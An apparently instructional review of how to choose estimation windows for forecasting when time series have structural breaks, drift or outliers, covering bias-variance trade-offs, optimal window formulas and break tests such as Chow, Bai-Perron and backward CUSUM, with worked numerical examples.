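# Choosing estimation windows for forecasting under structural instability

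## What an estimation window is and why its length matters

An estimation window is the stretch of past observations to which a forecaster fits a model. Suppose a forecaster has twelve yearly growth rates of a company's sales, in percent:

11, 8, 12, 9, 10, 13, 7, 10, 17, 22, 19, 22

Growth stayed near 10 percent for eight years, then seems to have moved to about 20 percent four years ago. If the forecaster uses average past growth as the forecast for next year, averaging all twelve years gives 13.3 percent, while averaging only the last four gives 20 percent. The forecasts differ only because of the window, since the data and method are the same.

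Neither number is obviously right. The average over twelve years combines two periods that may have little in common, while the average over four years uses very few observations. Economists face the same choice with real data. Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2014), in *Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters*, ask whether a forecast of inflation in 2018 should use the last 30 years of data or only the last ten.

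### Which observations each window holds

An expanding window, which econometricians often call a recursive window, starts at a fixed date and grows with every new observation. A rolling window has a fixed length and drops its oldest observation as each new one arrives. In the notation of Rossi and Inoue (2012), *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, an expanding window at date t holds observations 1 to t, and a rolling window of length R holds observations t − R + 1 to t. People who forecast stock returns typically pick one of these two, according to Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025), *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*.

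A post-break window holds only the observations after the last estimated break, that is, after the last date at which the process seems to have changed for good. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, call this the standard solution once a forecaster knows that a break has occurred. On the sales series the three windows look like this:

| Window | Years held at the end of year 12 | Forecast for year 13 | Years held at the end of year 13 |
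|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding | 1–12 | 13.3% | 1–13 |
| Rolling, six years long | 7–12 | 16.2% | 8–13 |
| Post-break, break after year 8 | 9–12 | 20.0% | 9–13 |

The rolling window still contains two years of slow growth, and the last of them will not drop out until the end of year 14. The post-break window contains none, but its contents depend on the breakpoint, which is the date of the break in a fitted model. If the forecaster had placed the breakpoint one year later, the window would contain three observations and the forecast would be 21 percent.

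### The forecasting model and its errors

The model behind these averages is about the simplest there is. Each observation equals a constant mean μ plus noise ε, the part of the outcome that varies from year to year for no reason the model covers:

yₜ = μ + εₜ

The forecaster estimates μ by the average over the window. For a quantity that keeps rising, a straight-line trend is more natural:

yₜ = a + b·t + εₜ

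Least squares picks the intercept a and slope b that minimize the sum of squared gaps between the line and the observations. On a logarithmic scale, a straight line means exponential growth, with a constant doubling time.

The sales example works for this model too. If each growth rate is a change in the natural logarithm of sales, times 100, adding the rates up from zero gives a series that reaches 160 in year 12. A line fitted to all twelve points rises by 13.0 a year and gives a forecast of 157 for year 13, which is below the level already reached. A line fitted to the last four points rises by 20.8 a year and gives a forecast of about 180. At these rates, sales would double every 5.3 years and every 3.3 years, respectively.

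To compare windows, a forecaster needs a measure of error. Imagine rerunning history many times with the same underlying process and fresh noise, and computing the forecast ŷ each time. Bias is the gap between the average of those forecasts and the mean μ that holds at the date under forecast:

bias = E[ŷ] − μ

Here E stands for the average over the reruns. Variance measures how widely the forecasts scatter around their own average:

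variance = E[(ŷ − E[ŷ])²]

For an average of w independent observations, each with noise variance σ², this comes to σ²/w, so a longer window gives a steadier forecast. The mean squared forecast error (MSFE) is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, and it splits into three parts:

MSFE = σ² + bias² + variance

The choice of window cannot reduce σ², the noise in the future observation. Pesaran and Timmermann use the same split for regression models in general.

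Suppose the true mean was 10 for eight years and has been 20 for the four years since, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2, so that σ² = 4. With all twelve years, two thirds of the observations come from a period when the mean was ten points lower, so the bias is −6.7 and the MSFE is 4 + 44.4 + 0.3, or about 48.8. With only the last four years, the bias is zero and the variance of the estimated mean is 1, so the MSFE is 5.0, which is far better. But if the mean had risen by only one point, from 10 to 11, the MSFE would be 4.8 for the full window and still 5.0 for the short one. The old data would then help slightly, even though they come from before the change. The forecaster does not know how large the change was, and the only evidence of it is the few observations in the short window.

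### Breaks, drift and outliers

A structural break is a sudden, lasting change in the parameters of the process, such as its level or slope. Drift is a gradual, continuing change in those parameters, as when mean growth rises by half a percentage point every year. An outlier is an unusual observation that leaves the parameters unchanged. For example, a company's sales might jump in the year it buys a competitor, after which growth returns to normal.

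Economists have built their methods on different assumptions about the kind of instability they face. Pesaran and Timmermann assume one or several sudden breaks. Inoue and colleagues let the parameters follow an unknown smooth function of time, so that small changes can occur at every date. The lecture notes *Quantitative methods in finance* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) treat breaks as the case in which it is wrong to assume smoothness in advance. Breaks can also occur in the variance of the noise rather than the mean, as Hansen (2012) notes in *Structural Breaks*. These may leave the forecast itself unchanged but alter how wide the interval around it should be.

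How a forecaster should treat old data depends on whether the instability is a break, drift or an outlier. After a large break, there is good reason to drop the data from before it. Under drift, there is no clear date at which to start the window, and observations become more misleading with age. After an outlier, the old data are as useful as ever, and a forecaster who drops them keeps the outlier, which should get the least weight.

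Near the end of a series, these cases look alike. At the end of year 9, the forecaster had just seen growth of 17 percent after eight years near 10. If that was an outlier, growth in year 10 should be about 10 percent. If it was a break, something like 17 is a fair guess, and if it was the start of an upward drift, the forecast should be higher. One observation can't show which it was. Three more years of data rule out a single odd year, but they don't separate a break from drift. The last four growth rates fit both a flat mean of 20 and a line that rises by 1.2 points a year. The standard error on that slope is about 1.0, so it is hardly distinguishable from zero. For year 16, the flat mean implies growth of 20 percent and the rising line implies nearly 27.

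Chen and Liu (1993) studied this problem for four types of disturbance, including an outlier confined to one observation and a lasting shift in level. They showed that statistical procedures may be unable to identify the type when the disturbance falls near the end of the series, because too little information is available. They added that this may justify using judgement alongside the statistics. A mistake also harms the forecast most near the end of the series, because an isolated outlier has little effect unless it occurs shortly before the forecast is made.

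Formal tests for breaks do not remove the ambiguity. When the break date is unknown, Hansen recommends searching for it only between 15 and 85 percent of the way through the sample, because estimates too close to either end are misleading. The standard tests therefore have little power to detect a break in the most recent period, which Hansen calls critical for forecasting.

### Backtests and forecast lead

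Since the true mean is never visible, forecasters estimate the MSFE from experience. A backtest makes forecasts from past dates with only the data then available and scores them on what followed. On the sales series, the forecaster can pretend to stand at the end of year 4, average years 1 to 4, compare the result with growth in year 5, and then move forward a year and repeat. Here are the average squared errors for an expanding window and for a rolling window of four years:

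| Years under forecast | Expanding window | Rolling window, four years |
|---|---|---|
| 5–8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| 9–12 | 78.7 | 51.0 |

The expanding window gave somewhat smaller errors before the change, and the rolling window gave much smaller errors after it. For year 9, however, both windows forecast 10 percent and missed by seven points. No choice of window protects against a break that hasn't happened yet. Pesaran and Timmermann set this problem aside by assuming that no break occurs in the forecast period.

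The forecast lead, which economists usually call the forecast horizon and write as h, is how far ahead we forecast. In the table above it is one year. The choice of window tends to matter more at longer leads, at least for trends, because two lines with different slopes keep moving apart. The two lines fitted to the logarithm of sales differ by a factor of about 1.26 in year 13 and 1.6 in year 16.

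Longer leads also leave fewer forecasts to score. With twelve observations and a first window of four, a backtest yields eight forecasts at a lead of one year but only five at a lead of four years. With a first window of eight, those counts fall to four and one. Rossi and Inoue also warn that a researcher who tries only one window may miss predictive power that another length would have revealed, while one who tries many and reports the best may mistake luck for predictive power.

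### Window lengths by convention

Inoue and colleagues write that forecasters conventionally set the window arbitrarily or from past experience, and Li, Lyu and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting*, call the choice "typically ad hoc". For forecasting financial risk, Li and colleagues cite windows of 250 or 500 trading days, and banking rules that require at least 250 observations. For choosing portfolios, they cite windows of five or ten years.

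A commonly used window can still be too short. Investors typically apply the textbook portfolio method, which weighs each asset's expected return against its risk, using estimates from 60 or 120 months of data. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, calculated that with 25 assets, this method would need a window of about 3,000 months, or 250 years, before it could be expected to beat an equal split of the money.

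Even researchers studying the same question use windows of very different lengths. Rossi and Inoue collected the windows used in well-known papers on forecasting exchange rates and found lengths from 42 to 216 observations. Some of the data are monthly and some quarterly; in calendar time, the windows run from under eight years to 26 years. Results in Capponi and colleagues suggest that no single fixed length would be adequate in all periods. On returns of 17 American industry portfolios, their medium and long windows did worse in the 1990 recession than a constant forecast of zero, while their shortest window did slightly better than that forecast. In the 2001 recession, their best long window came close to the best result of any method they tried.

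Forecasters sometimes have a specific reason for choosing a window's length. Pesaran and Smith (2024), in *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns*, recount a parliamentary hearing in May 2023 at which a committee chair asked Huw Pill, chief economist of the Bank of England, why an institution more than 300 years old looked at only the last 30 years when considering the risks to inflation. Pill answered that monetary policy had worked differently in those 30 years, under inflation targeting. This is an argument for a post-break window whose start date comes from knowledge of policy rather than from a statistical test. Pesaran and Smith's account also shows a drawback. The 30 years up to 2019 contained no large real shocks like the pandemic or the effects of the war in Ukraine, so a window confined to them holds little evidence on how inflation responds to such events.

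How to choose the window is still an open question for some widely used models. In some of these, the forecaster first condenses a large set of economic series into a few estimated factors. Djogbenou (2026), in *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities*, found no existing procedure for choosing the window in this case and developed one.

These conventions don help with a series of only fifteen points, which a young measure of AI capability might have. A rolling window of 60 observations would include the entire series, as would a ten-year window on data that began three years ago. Pesaran and Timmermann offer a rule that also applies to short series, which is to have at least two to three times as many observations as unknown parameters. A straight line has two parameters, so the minimum is four to six points, and any length from there to fifteen is possible. The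 choice within that range greatly affects how precisely the slope is estimated. With evenly spaced points and the same noise, the standard error of a slope fitted to four points is about seven and a half times that of a slope fitted to all fifteen, whereas going from 120 points to 60 multiplies it by less than three.

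## The trade-off between too little data and stale data

Old observations make a forecast steadier, but they bias it if the process has since changed. Pesaran and Timmermann (1999), in *Model Instability and Choice of Observation Window*, found that the best window depends partly on the size of the break and how long ago it occurred. In simple cases, a few lines of algebra give the best window length.

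### One break in a mean

Suppose the mean of a series shifted by d at a date that the forecaster knows. The series has n observations from after the break and m from before it, all with independent noise of standard deviation s, so that s² is the σ² of the earlier formulas. If the forecaster averages all m + n observations, the old ones put the forecast off by md/(m + n), and the variance of the average is s²/(m + n). Leaving aside the noise in the future observation, the MSFE is:

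estimation error = (md/(m + n))² + s²/(m + n)

With a post-break window, m is zero and the estimation error is s²/n. Pooling all the data therefore gives a smaller error when

(md/(m + n))² < s²/n − s²/(m + n)

The right-hand side equals s²m/(n(m + n)). Dividing both sides by s²m²/(m + n)² leaves

d²/s² < 1/m + 1/n

The forecaster could estimate the size of the break as the difference between the old average and the new one. This estimate has variance s²(1/m + 1/n), so pooling gives better forecasts when the break is smaller than the estimate's standard error.

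It is also possible to use only some of the old data. Let p be the share of old observations in the window, m/(m + n). The estimation error is then p²d² + (1 − p)s²/n, which is smallest at p = s²/(2nd²). As a number of old observations, this is

best m = n/(2nd²/s² − 1)

If the denominator is zero or negative, the error keeps falling as the window lengthens, and the forecaster should use all the old data. Here is the estimation error, in units of s², with four observations after the break:

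| Old observations used | d = 0.25s | d = 0.5s | d = s | d = 2s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.203 | 0.210 | 0.240 | 0.360 |
| 2 | 0.174 | 0.194 | 0.278 | 0.611 |
| 4 | 0.141 | 0.1875 | 0.375 | 1.125 |
| 8 | 0.111 | 0.194 | 0.528 | 1.861 |
| 16 | 0.090 | 0.210 | 0.690 | 2.610 |

After a break of half a standard deviation, including four old observations cuts the estimation error by a quarter, from 0.25s² to 0.1875s², but including more loses part of that reduction. After a break of two standard deviations, even one old observation raises the error to 0.36s². The formula for the best m gives 0.13 in that case, so the best whole number is zero. A single old observation helps only if d²/s² is below 1 + 1/n. With n = 4, the forecaster should therefore drop all pre-break data if the break is larger than about 1.12 standard deviations.

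The gains are modest even where they exist. In the earlier example where mean sales growth rose from 10 to 11, or by half a standard deviation of the noise, the best window is the last eight years. Its MSFE is 4.75, against 5.0 for the last four years and 4.8 for all twelve. In general, the best m reduces the estimation error of the post-break window to

(s²/n)(1 − s²/(4nd²))

so the saving shrinks as the break gets larger or recedes into the past. Brock and Nagler (2026), in *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization*, derive an error bound of the same shape for linear regression, and closely related ones for step functions and neural networks.

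Adding pre-break data can raise the MSFE much more than it can lower it. With four observations after the break, the post-break window has an MSFE of 1.25s², of which s² is future noise, so older data can never lower it by more than a fifth. If the break is two standard deviations, adding eight pre-break observations raises the MSFE to 2.86s².

Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, test whether d is large enough for the post-break window to forecast more accurately than pooling, rather than whether d differs from zero, as in a conventional test. This requires stronger evidence. When the break date is known, the 5 percent critical value rises from 3.84 to 7.00. In a large database of macroeconomic and financial series, the standard test found two to three times as many breaks as their test did. Forecasts that allowed only for the breaks their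 test found had a substantially lower average MSFE than forecasts that allowed for every break the standard test found.

On a very short series, however, failing to find a break is weak evidence that pooling is safe. If a break of one standard deviation has eight observations before it and four after, pooling all twelve more than doubles the estimation error, from 0.25s² to 0.53s². A conventional test at the 5 percent level would miss this break about 63 percent of the time, even if the forecaster knew the break date and the noise variance. With Boot and Pick's critical value, the test would miss it about 84 percent of the time.

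### Regressions and changes in the noise

A mean is the simplest regression, with a constant as its only predictor. In their paper on selecting the window, Pesaran and Timmermann extend the result to regressions with several predictors whose coefficients change at the break. They also let the noise variance change. If the predictors behave the same way before and after the break, the best share of old observations is

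p = (1 − ψ)/(2(nR − ψ))

Here ψ is the old noise variance minus the new one, all divided by the new one. R measures the size of the break. It is the square of the shift that the break causes in the forecast, divided by the new noise variance and by a number roughly equal to the number of predictors. For a mean with constant noise, R is d²/s² and ψ is zero, so the formula reduces to the p derived above.

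R depends on the current values of the predictors. Two coefficients may have changed a lot in ways that cancel out at today's values, so the old data do not harm today's forecast, although they may harm the next one. Additional predictors tend to lower R and so favor a longer window, because the forecaster must estimate more coefficients from the same few recent observations.

Old data are more useful if they are less noisy than new data. With n = 4 and a break of one standard deviation, the best share of old observations in the window is 12.5 percent when the noise is constant, and about 18 percent when the old noise had half the standard deviation of the new. Pesaran and Timmermann conclude that if the only change was a rise in the noise variance, the forecaster should use the full data set but base the forecast interval on the new variance alone.

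If the old data are noisier than the recent data, lengthening the window can first raise the estimation error and then lower it. Suppose the mean never changed, but the old noise variance was four times the new one. Starting from four recent observations, adding one old observation raises the mean squared estimation error from 0.25 to 0.32 times the new noise variance. The error is back at 0.25 with eight old observations, so including old data helps only if there are more than eight. The error rises at first because a plain average gives noisy and precise observations the same weight. Optimal weights, covered in a later section, avoid this problem.

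The regression formula assumes that the predictors are independent of the noise at all dates. This fails in an autoregression, where the predictors are past values of the series. The case for using old data can be stronger in autoregressions. In *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks*, Pesaran and Timmermann prove that breaks in the autoregressive coefficients or the noise variance leave forecasts unbiased on average, provided the series' long-run mean doesn't change.

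Nocciola (2019), in *Finite sample forecast properties and window length under breaks in cointegrated systems*, obtained similar results for cointegrated series, which wander individually but keep a stable relation to one another. In one simulation, that relation weakened ten observations before the forecast. Forecasts were worst when the window included five pre-break observations, but with twenty or more they were better than forecasts using only post-break data. The best window included 100 pre-break observations, the most Nocciola tried. When the break occurred 100 observations before the forecast, the best window included only three pre-break observations.

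### Drift in a mean

The simplest model of drift is a random walk, in which the level moves each period by a random step with mean zero and variance q. A forecaster who averages the last N observations misses part of each recent step, because some of the observations are older than the step. The missed fraction runs from nearly zero for the oldest step in the window to nearly one for the latest. The average of its square is about one third, so the N steps together add about qN/3 to the squared error:

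estimation error ≈ s²/N + qN/3

This is smallest when

N ≈ √(3s²/q)

Now let the level move by the same amount b in every period. The average then describes the level at the middle of the window, about N/2 periods ago, as Vansteenberghe notes for rolling regressions in general. The forecast lags behind by about bN/2, so

estimation error ≈ s²/N + b²N²/4

and the best length is

N ≈ ∛(2s²/b²)

The two rules can give very different answers for steps of the same size. With s = 2, the best window is about seven observations if the steps are random with a standard deviation of 0.5, but about three if the level rises steadily by 0.5 per period. Random steps partly cancel, so the squared gap between an old observation and the current level grows in proportion to the observation's age. Steady steps add up, so the squared gap grows with the square of the age. Old data therefore adds far more error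 under a steady rise, and the best window length is less sensitive to the rate of change. Halving the step size doubles the best window under a random walk but lengthens it by only about 60 percent under a steady rise.

Under a random walk, a window twice or half as long as the best one raises the estimation error by only 25 percent. Under a steady rise, a window twice as long raises it by 67 percent and one half as long by 42 percent, so a shorter window is safer when the forecaster is unsure of the best length.

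Hirano and Wright (2018), in *Analyzing Cross-Validation for Forecasting with Structural Instability*, derive the random-walk rule for regressions and express the best window as a share of the sample. In their examples, the best window is the whole sample under the slowest drift, the last 35 percent when the steps are five times as large, and the last 17 percent when they are ten times as large. Foster and Nelson (1996), in *Continuous Record Asymptotics for Rolling Sample Variance Estimators*, had already derived optimal window lengths for estimating the changing variances and covariances of asset returns.

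Other work gives the best window length as a power of the number of observations, T. Inoue and colleagues, who assume smooth drift, prove that the best window grows in proportion to T^(2/3). Djogbenou reaches the same rate by balancing two parts of the error in the estimated coefficients, one of order 1/√R and one of order R/T, where R is the window length. *Estimating Time-Varying Parameters of Various Smoothness in Linear Models via Kernel Regression* (2024) derives a window that grows with √T for coefficients that follow a random walk.

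These results agree with the two rules above. In both theories, the total change over the sample stays about the same as T grows, so the steps must get smaller. Smooth steps shrink in proportion to 1/T, and putting b = c/T into the cube-root rule gives a window proportional to T^(2/3). Random steps partly cancel, so they need to shrink only in proportion to 1/√T. This makes q proportional to 1/T, and the square-root rule then gives a window proportional to √T. The power is larger for smooth drift because its steps shrink faster as T grows. When the steps are the same size, smooth drift calls for a shorter window than a random walk, as the example with s = 2 showed.

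### Trends

A forecaster who notices a steady rise can fit a line and avoid the lag. The slope is then one more parameter to estimate, and it is much more sensitive to the length of the window than a mean is. With N evenly spaced points, one period apart, the variance of the least-squares slope is

12s²/(N(N² − 1))

Halving the window doubles the variance of an estimated mean but multiplies the variance of an estimated slope by about eight. Having half as many points accounts for a factor of two, and covering half the time span accounts for a factor of four. Collecting twice as many points over the same period therefore only about halves the slope's variance, which helps much less than going twice as far back.

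Errors in the slope also grow with the forecast lead. At a lead of h periods, the variance of the fitted line is

s²[1/N + 12(h + (N − 1)/2)²/(N(N² − 1))]

The term h + (N − 1)/2 is the distance from the middle of the window to the date under forecast. In units of s², this comes to:

| Points in the window | Lead of 1 | Lead of 4 | Lead of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.50 | 6.30 | 18.30 |
| 8 | 0.61 | 1.46 | 3.27 |
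| 16 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.77 |

Eight periods ahead, a line fitted to four points has about 24 times the variance of a line fitted to sixteen. For a forecast from a constant mean, the ratio would be four at every lead.

A long window is also riskier for a trend, because it can distort both the slope and the current level. Suppose a series of sixteen points rises by 1 per period in the first half and by 2 in the second, with no jump in between. Even without noise, a line fitted to all sixteen points has a slope of 1.5 and ends 1.75 units below the true level, because it cuts across the bend. The forecast h periods ahead is then too low by 1.75 + 0.5h, which is 2.25 at one period and 5.75 at eight. On a logarithmic scale, such a bend means that the doubling time has halved. If it fell from twelve months to six, the full-window line would give a doubling time of eight months and start the forecast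 from too low a level.

Whether the forecaster should drop the first eight points still depends on the noise. Pesaran and Timmermann's simple formula does not apply, since time itself is the predictor and takes different values before and after the break. For this example, though, the estimation error is easy to compute. The table gives it at a lead of four periods for a line fitted to the eight recent points plus some of the older ones:

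| Old points added | s = 0.5 | s = 2 | s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 5.9 | 36.6 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 4.4 | 24.9 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 6.1 | 21.1 |
| 8 | 14.2 | 15.9 | 25.3 |

When noise is low (s = 2), including two pre-break points reduces the error by about a quarter, but including all eight nearly triples it. When noise is higher (s = 5), the line fitted to the full window still has the wrong slope and ends too low, but it forecasts better than the line fitted only to post-break points.

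Including a few points from before the bend helps here because the path changes slope without jumping. A point just before the bend lies close to the new line extended backwards, and the gap grows by only one unit for each period further back. After a jump in level, even the last point before the jump would be off by the jump's full size.

### Quantities the forecaster does not know

To use these formulas after a break, a forecaster needs d, s and the break date. Under random-walk drift, the forecaster needs s and q. In either case, the forecaster has to estimate them from the same short series.

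The obvious estimate of d is the difference between the averages before and after the break, but noise inflates the square of this difference, which on average exceeds d² by s²(1/m + 1/n). Suppose there was no break, and the forecaster compares the last four observations with the eight before them. The squared difference will average 0.375s². If the forecaster uses that value for d², the formula gives a best m of two, when the right choice is to use all eight.

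Estimates of s can mislead in the opposite direction, because a forecaster who overlooks a break counts it as noise. In the sales series from the previous section, the growth rates have a standard deviation of 5.3 around their overall average, but only about 2.1 around the separate averages for the first eight and last four years. Ignoring the break would make the estimated noise variance about six times too high, and old data would seem more useful than they are.

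The effect of misplacing the break date depends on the size of the break. Suppose again that four observations follow the break. If the break is five standard deviations, as in the original sales example, including one observation from before the break raises the estimation error from 0.25s² to 1.2s², while dropping one from after the break raises it only to 0.33s². If the break is half a standard deviation, including one observation from before the break lowers the error to 0.21s². Hirano and Wright likewise find that the risk is asymmetric around the best starting date, and that the direction of the asymmetry depends on the size of the break.

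Pesaran and Timmermann tested a method that puts estimates of the unknown quantities into the formula. In one simulation of 100 observations, a coefficient rose from 1 to 1.5 after observation 75. When the forecaster knew the break date, the post-break window reduced the MSFE by 25.0 percent relative to the full sample, and the formula's window reduced it by 23.3 percent. When the forecaster also had to estimate the date, the reductions fell to 13.7 and 12.4 percent. The formula did better than the post-break window when only the noise variance changed, but it generally did slightly worse because of errors in the estimated size and date of the break.

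Hirano and Wright's simulations suggest that the method is useful mainly for reducing the error caused by false breaks. With a break of one noise standard deviation halfway through 100 observations, its scaled error was 2.41, against 2.23 for a window starting at the estimated break. Almost no improvement was possible in this case because the best m is about half an observation. When the series had no break, the method's error was 3.47, against 5.35 for the window starting at the falsely estimated break.

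Drift is just as hard to measure. With s = 2 and q = 0.25, the change between consecutive observations has a variance of q + 2s² = 8.25, and only 3 percent of this comes from drift. A few dozen observations are too few to estimate such a small share precisely. For smooth drift, Inoue and colleagues call their T^(2/3) result "not useful in practice", because it leaves out an unknown constant.

Some methods choose a window without knowing the drift. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, also split the error into a statistical part, which falls as 1/√r when the window holds the latest r observations, and a part due to drift. They prove that their algorithm's error is within a constant factor of the best bound any r could give. The guarantee is strong for long series, but on a series of fifteen points the constant factor can matter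 more than the choice between five and ten points.

The formula may help little even when the series is long. Hirano and Wright applied the version with estimated inputs to 210 quarterly macroeconomic series from 1959 to 2017. On average, its forecasts had a root mean squared error 2.6 percent higher than forecasts using the full sample.

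## Dating a break and estimating only on the data after it

Estimating only on post-break data avoids this trade-off, so the size of the break affects only how easily it can be found. This works well on a long series with a large break, but the search for the break often fails on a short series.

### Testing for a break at an unknown date

Suppose first that the forecaster has a particular date in mind. The classic test, named after the economist Gregory Chow, fits the model once to the whole series and then separately to the data on each side of the date. If S₀ is the sum of squared residuals from the single fit, S₁ the total from the two separate fits, k the number of parameters and T the number of observations, the test statistic is

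F = ((S₀ − S₁)/k) / (S₁/(T − 2k))

Splitting the data never makes the fit worse, so a large F means that the fit improved by more than noise would explain.

When the date is unknown, the forecaster computes F at every candidate date and keeps the largest value. On the sales series from the first section, with a constant mean as the model, the values around the peak are:

| Break placed after year | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
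|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 4.5 | 14.8 | 58.0 | 30.3 | 6.5 |

The F statistic is largest at year 8, where the split also leaves the smallest sum of squared residuals. The search therefore provides both a test for a break and an estimate of its date.

The largest of many statistics will often be high by luck, so the search needs a higher critical value. Ten independent tests at the 5 percent level would produce at least one false alarm 40 percent of the time. Tests at neighboring dates share most of their data, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. For one changing parameter, the 1 percent critical value is 6.63 for a test at a known date, while Hansen gives 12.16 for a search over the middle 70 percent of the sample.

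Those critical values come from large-sample theory, and Hansen warns that in small samples the test finds far too many breaks. For quarterly US GDP from 1960 to 2011, the probability of getting a statistic that large without any break was 0.8 percent under this theory. Hansen then simulated series that had no break but had noise of the same size as the real residuals, and ran the same search on each. Based on these simulations, the probability was 10.6 percent, so the evidence for a break was no longer significant.

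Antoshin, Berg and Souto (2008), in *Testing for Structural Breaks in Small Samples*, recommend simulating critical values in this way for each sample. Their version of the test performed substantially better than the standard one for most kinds of data, in samples as small as 50 observations. Tests can also give too few false alarms. El-Shagi and Giesen (2010), in *Testing for Structural Breaks at Unknown Time*, found that a closely related test on 100 observations gave only about two thirds as many as it should. A forecaster with fifteen observations can't tell from the published tables whether a test will give too many false alarms or too few.

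### Several breaks

A series may have broken more than once. Bai and Perron (2003), in *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models*, choose the break dates that minimize the total sum of squared residuals across all segments. Trying every combination of dates separately would soon take too long, but the same segments recur in many combinations. A series of 15 observations, for example, contains only 120 possible segments. The algorithm computes the sum of squared residuals for each segment, then uses the best divisions into two segments to find the best division into three. The number of regressions grows only with the square of the sample size, however many breaks the forecaster allows.

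More breaks always fit at least as well, so the forecaster needs a penalty. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), also called the Schwarz criterion, is

BIC = T·ln(S/T) + p·ln(T)

where S is the sum of squared residuals and p the number of estimated quantities, here the means plus the break dates. The forecaster picks the number of breaks with the lowest value. If every segment of the sales series must hold at least two years, BIC is 41.6 with no break, 23.6 with one and 26.9 with two, so it selects one break.

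The minimum segment length matters a great deal here. If a segment could be a single year, twelve segments would fit the twelve years perfectly, and BIC would fall without limit. The software company Estima warns users of its Bai–Perron routine that with a very short minimum, BIC can keep falling as breaks are added, and the procedure picks out outliers.

Hansen describes a shortcut for a forecaster who wants only the last break. The forecaster tests the whole sample and, if the test detects a break, splits the sample there and tests the later part, repeating this until the test detects no more breaks.

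### Trimming and the end of the series

As the first section noted, the usual search ignores the first and last 15 percent of the sample. This is called trimming. On a series of fifteen points, different rules leave these candidates:

| Rule | Break may fall after observation | Candidate dates |
|---|---|---|
| At least one point on each side | 1–14 | 14 |
| 15 percent trimming | 3–12 | 10 |
| At least four points on each side | 4–11 | 8 |
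| At least six points on each side | 6–9 | 4 |
| At least ten points on each side | none | 0 |

The four- and six-point rules require two and three observations for each parameter of a straight line. Under the six-point rule, a break cannot be detected until six observations have followed it, and the series is too short to allow a second break.

van Norden (2010), in *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, calls trimming "an awkward restriction" when the question is about current trends. Relaxing it brings false alarms. In simulations of 652 monthly observations without a break, a test at the 5 percent level found one 5.9 percent of the time with 15 percent trimming, and 8.6 percent of the time with 5 percent trimming. When van Norden cut the series to 120 months, even 20 percent trimming gave false alarms about 9 percent of the time. What counts is the number of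 observations after the candidate date, so a percentage rule that is safe on a long series may not be safe on a short one.

*Testing for Structural Stability in the Whole Sample* points out that two analysts with the same data may reach opposite conclusions because they trimmed differently, and proposes tests that need no trimming.

The econometrician Donald Andrews also designed a test for breaks at the end of a sample. It compares the size of the last few residuals with that of every earlier run of the same length. To test the last three of fifteen points, the forecaster has ten earlier runs, which overlap. The p-value is the share of those runs that are at least as extreme as the last one, so it moves in steps of 10 percent. The test can reject at the 5 percent level only when the last run is more extreme than all ten, which happens by chance well over 5 percent of the time.

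The end-of-sample test works better with more data, but it is slow to detect moderate changes. Van Norden simulated quarterly productivity growth averaging 1.4 percent a year and ran the test at the true break date. The test needed about six quarters to have an even chance of detecting a doubling of growth, and about five years to have the same chance of detecting a 50 percent increase. In actual Canadian data, signs of a break often vanished soon after they appeared. The evidence for a break around 2001 disappeared at the start of 2002, as new observations arrived and the statistical agency revised the old ones.

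### Running the test backwards

The CUSUM (cumulative sum) test forecasts each observation from all earlier ones and keeps a running total of the errors. While the process is stable, the errors tend to cancel. After a break, they mostly have the same sign, so the total drifts until it crosses a boundary.

If the break is recent, the forward total of forecast errors contains a long run of noise from before it. *Backward CUSUM for Testing and Monitoring Structural Change (2020)* proposes adding up the same errors from the latest observation backwards. On the sales series, the last four errors are 7.0, 11.2, 7.1 and 9.5, leaving aside a small scaling correction, so the backward total reaches 34.8 after four terms, while the forward total ends at 32.4 after eleven. Noise in a total grows with the square root of the number of terms, so the backward total is much stronger evidence of a break. The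 paper shows that the backward test can have much higher power than the conventional one and detect a break sooner.

In 1999, Pesaran and Timmermann proposed reversed CUSUM procedures for setting the estimation window. These start from the most recent observations and extend the sample into the past until the older data no longer fit. In the sales series, the average of years 9 to 12 is 20, and the next observation back, year 8, differs from that average by ten points, which is a sign to stop. The procedure needs a few recent observations to start from, so it can't find a break among them.

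CUSUM tests also have low power in general. In El-Shagi and Giesen's simulations with 100 observations and a break in the middle, the traditional CUSUM test detected even the largest breaks only 25 percent of the time at the 10 percent significance level.

### Low power and imprecise dates

The other tests in that comparison did better, but they still performed poorly on short series. El-Shagi and Giesen sized each break so that a test with a known break date would typically just reach a given significance level, and would therefore detect the break about half the time. The best tests for an unknown date detected it less than 40 percent of the time.

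Fifteen points make matters worse. Take a shift in a mean and suppose that the forecaster knows the standard deviation of the noise, s. The table gives the chance that the statistic at the true date exceeds the 1 percent critical value, first for a known date and then for a search:

| Size of break | 3 points after it, date known | 3 points after it, date searched | 7 points after it, date known | 7 points after it, date searched |
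|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 15% | 3% | 26% | 6% |
| 2s | 70% | 35% | 90% | 65% |
| 3s | 98% | 88% | over 99% | 99% |

A search can also reject at a neighboring date, so its real power is somewhat higher than this. Even so, when a break of two standard deviations is three observations old, having to search for its date roughly halves the chance of detecting it. The previous section showed that in a similar case, with four observations after the break, including even one observation from before it makes the forecast worse. Some breaks are large enough to spoil the forecast but too small to detect in a short series.

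The date is just as uncertain. After a shift of two standard deviations, the first new observation lies closer to the old mean than to the new one 16 percent of the time, which pulls the estimated date too late. A standard interval for the date, which Hansen takes from work by Jushan Bai, has a simple form for a mean:

estimated date ± c·s²/d²

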